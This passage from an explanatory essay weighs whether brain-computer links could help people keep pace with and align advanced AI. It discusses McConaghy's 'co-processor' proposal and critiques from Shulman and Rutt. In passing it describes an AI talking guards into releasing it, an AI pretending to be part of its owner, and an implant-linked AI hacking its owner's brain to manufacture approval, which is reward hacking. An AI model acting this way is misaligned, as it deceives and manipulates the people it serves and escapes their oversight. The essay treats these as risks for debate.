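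This saved far more time than any plausible brain link could, but it didn't give anyone an understanding of the proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that nobody could yet explain it from beginning to end, including Alpöge, who had drafted a version in ordinary prose with Claude. That draft ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. It is still a draft, and it rests on 13 assumptions that it doesn't prove.

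A shorter proof would most help mathematicians who want to understand it. Five days after the first release, a version appeared with about 76,000 lines, which would take 53 hours to read at the same pace, instead of six years. Nobody would actually read it that fast, because Lean is much harder to read than prose. But the number of lines fell by a factor of more than 200, and no known way of putting information into the brain speeds up reading by anywhere near that much.

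Most work has no proof checker. A programmer can write tests for a refund system, but no program can certify that a lease suits a tenant or that a hospital's plan for the winter is wise. A check can also cover less than people assume. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about an AI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI had released a written proof together with a Lean proof, but the paper showed that the two didn't correspond, so the Lean check, though sound, didn't verify the written proof.

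### Would a faster link make AI safer?

Musk also wants people to keep pace because he expects faster human communication to improve alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people want. According to 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), he thinks that even if AI is friendly and willing to serve people, information still passes between people and machines too slowly.

The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy has worked this idea out in more detail in a proposal he calls "bci/acc", short for brain-computer interface accelerationism. He explained it in early 2024 in The Jim Rutt Show's *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism (bci/acc)*. He expected AI far more capable than any person within three to ten years, and feared it might care as little about people's wishes as people care about ants' wishes. He doesn't think anyone could keep such an AI locked up, since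 it could talk its guards into letting it out. So he wants people to become powerful enough to compete with it by connecting their brains to computers that work for them alone.

McConaghy proposes giving each person a "co-processor", an AI that starts out much weaker than her brain. The link would continually send it signals from her brain about what she likes and dislikes. He compares this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers that score well. Here the AI would learn only from her feedback. As the link got faster, she could let the co-processor grow until it had a thousand times the power of her brain. He thinks its long history with her would keep it acting in her interest.

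To get there, he wants companies to start with headsets that need no surgery and let people send silent messages. He expects that once millions of people used these headsets, those users would want faster connections and become more willing to accept implants.

In 2017 Andres Salazar-Gomez and colleagues tested a very simple form of this feedback. Volunteers wore EEG caps while they watched a robot sort objects into two bins. When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic signal, and the robot could use it to switch bins without the volunteer pressing anything. But each signal conveyed only that the robot was wrong, and only if the volunteer had noticed.

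That seriously limits McConaghy's plan. A programmer's brain may react at once to a misspelt heading, but it won't react to a flaw on line 4,000 if she hasn't read that far, or to a refund rule whose consequences she hasn't worked out. The plan works only if the amount of useful feedback rises with the speed of the link. McConaghy believes it would because, he says, he thinks much faster than he can speak. But if the limit is mostly how fast people think, the co-processor would soon become too advanced for the programmer's feedback to help it.

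### The slowest part

With a perfect link, the programmer's hour would shrink to 24 minutes of judging and 12 minutes of the AI's work. An AI that did the same job without her would need only the 12 minutes, so it would be three times as fast as the pair. If AI then became ten times faster, the pair would need 25.2 minutes and the AI alone would need 1.2, making it 21 times as fast. As AI gets faster, including her slows the work by a larger factor, so it makes sense only if her judgment is worth the delay.

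Jim Rutt, the podcast's host, made much the same objection. He told McConaghy that AIs tied to people might fall far behind AIs that aren't, so controlling the first kind would be like learning to control a skateboard while ignoring the Lamborghini. McConaghy agreed that this was a risk. He hopes people will start with an advantage, because they own nearly all the money, chips and factories, but he called the outcome "a big open question".

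Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, is more pessimistic. In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023), he argues that the enhancements on offer would let people keep up with human-level AI for a few weeks or months at most. AI research would keep improving the machine while the brain stayed the same, so the combination would soon effectively be an AI.

The hardware gives some support to this view. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes Nick Bostrom, who notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. He adds that copies of a program could pool everything they had learned in the past hour. A link might let a person receive the results, but she would still have to take them in at her brain's pace.

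### Good aims and open doors

A faster link would help most when an AI misunderstands what people want. An AI trying to help someone who asks for a cheap holiday might book her a bunk in a 20-bed dormitory because it has too little information about her. More information would fix that, but a sentence or two would probably be enough.

A brain link wouldn't fix an AI that understands its user perfectly but has different aims. Shulman argues that an AI that is trying to help will understand speech so well that it hardly needs a link, and that people shouldn't let an AI they distrust read and write to their brains. He thinks people are limited more by how fast they think than by how fast they communicate.

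In his conversation with McConaghy, Rutt raised the danger of letting a link write to the brain. They had just agreed that hackers succeed mostly by fooling people, and it occurred to Rutt that an AI might use a link to hack humans. An AI that can only talk has to persuade someone, but one that could control her neurons might not need to. McConaghy replied that the co-processor would exchange far more information with its owner than with the outside world, and that the idea of it hacking her would make no sense if it were truly part of her. But he accepted that it might only pretend to be.

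People might not notice the difference between their own thoughts and those an implant produced. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the parietal cortex of patients who were awake during brain surgery. The patients reported an urge to move a hand or to speak, which they experienced as their own wish. With stronger currents, some believed they had moved when their muscles had stayed still. An urge to move a hand is very different from a political opinion, which no implant can write. But the experiment suggests that if one ever could, the person might not feel that the opinion came from outside.

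Feedback makes this worse. An AI that learns to earn approval normally has to do something its owner approves of. If it could stimulate her brain through an implant, producing the approval directly might be easier. She would keep giving it top marks, and McConaghy's method of keeping it on her side would have led it astray.

A link that could only read from the brain would avoid that problem, but people would still lose privacy. McConaghy himself thinks privacy is the biggest obstacle to mass use, since a company or government that controlled the software could see what people were thinking. Shulman mentions one case where people might want mind-reading. If American and Chinese leaders signed a treaty about AI, it might let each side check that the other was telling the truth. Both sides would need to trust the machine a great deal, and the leaders would have to be willing to wear it.

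### Could a small gain still help?

A link could be useful even if people couldn't keep pace with AI forever. Shulman thinks enhancement could help if it came early enough to improve people's decisions while they still make the important ones.

A 1.3-times speedup might then be worth having. If a hundred safety researchers had two years to make a new kind of AI safe, and a link made them all 1.3 times as fast, they would do as much work as they otherwise could in two years and seven months. However, the people building more powerful AI could buy the same link and speed up too.

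Rutt uses chess as an example of how long a partnership between people and computers can last. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For about 18 years afterward, Rutt says, a strong player working with a computer could still beat any computer playing alone. Now the computer does better by itself. He thinks other fields might go through a similar period, though it could be only a tenth as long.

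McConaghy had seen something similar at his first company, which made software that designed new electronic circuits. Engineers kept rejecting the designs for reasons that the software's simulator didn't cover, and the company did better once it let them guide the search. But these engineers and the chess players were useful because they had knowledge that the machine lacked, and they could pass on enough of it with an ordinary screen, keyboard and mouse.

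A link would also have to arrive in time. *We have to Upgrade*, the LessWrong post that Shulman was answering, argues that people can have a good future only if they become superintelligent themselves. It estimated in 2023 that this would take about 15 years, and that people would lose control of AI in about six. One reader thought 15 years was far too optimistic, because testing such an upgrade on people would alone take about that long, even if researchers already had one that worked on chimpanzees.

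*Not prosthetics*, a post from May 2026, points out that brain-implant companies are currently building narrow medical products, such as cursor control for people who are paralysed, rather than attempting such an upgrade. Its author would like someone to work on expanding memory or adding to the brain's computing power, but doubts that the market will pay for it.

Slowing AI development would also narrow the gap. Another reader of *We have to Upgrade* thought the same effort would gain more time if spent on slowing AI than on speeding up research on enhancing people. McConaghy doubts a slowdown would hold, because a single developer who ignored it could overtake everyone else.

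### Whose thinking is it?

McConaghy answers the problem of the slow human differently, and argues that if the co-processor is part of the person, its thinking is also the person's, so the person isn't slow.

Philosophers have argued about a similar idea since 1998, when Andy Clark and David Chalmers published *The Extended Mind*. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. To get to the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto that memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind even though it is outside his head.

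They don't think this is true of every notebook. Otto always has his with him, finds things in it easily, and trusts what he reads there without checking. He also wrote the address down because he had once accepted that it was right.

An AI could meet the first three conditions but often not the fourth, because it gives a person conclusions she has never considered. Alpöge guided Claude through weeks of work on the Riemann hypothesis, yet he says he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument. It would be odd to say that he had already thought of ideas he is still trying to understand. If the fourth condition matters, most of the proof wasn't part of his mind when he published it. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether it does.

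"The Extended Mind" also gives people less reason to want an implant. If something outside the skull can be part of a person's mind, then an AI on her phone could be too, as long as she always has it and relies on it as Otto relies on his notebook. A link might let her consult the AI faster, but the thinking could be hers without it.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, two of the best-known critics, say that Clark and Chalmers mistake working closely with a mind for being part of one. They also argue that the ink in Otto's notebook means something only because people have agreed on how to read it, while a thought has meaning without any such agreement. An AI is a harder case than a notebook because it can work things out, but that may count against McConaghy, since something that reasons for itself looks more like a second thinker. If the programmer sat beside a brilliant colleague all day and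 used his ideas, she would get a lot more done, but nobody would say she had come up with them.

McConaghy hopes that the whole system would feel like one person to its owner, but he also expects the machine to insist that it is the owner whether or not that is true. Desmurget's patients show that an urge produced by an electrode can feel like one's own. If the co-processor were a thousand times as powerful as the owner's brain, the brain would do about 0.1% of the computing. McConaghy accepts where this leads, and imagines a 90-year-old on her deathbed who gives up her biological brain as if clipping a fingernail and carries on as the machine.

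If the AI counts as part of the person linked to it, she would be as fast as the AI by definition, but she would be no better at noticing its mistakes. Writing about generative AI in 2025, Clark still held that people have always thought with the help of their tools, and he said they will have to get much better at judging when to trust this one.
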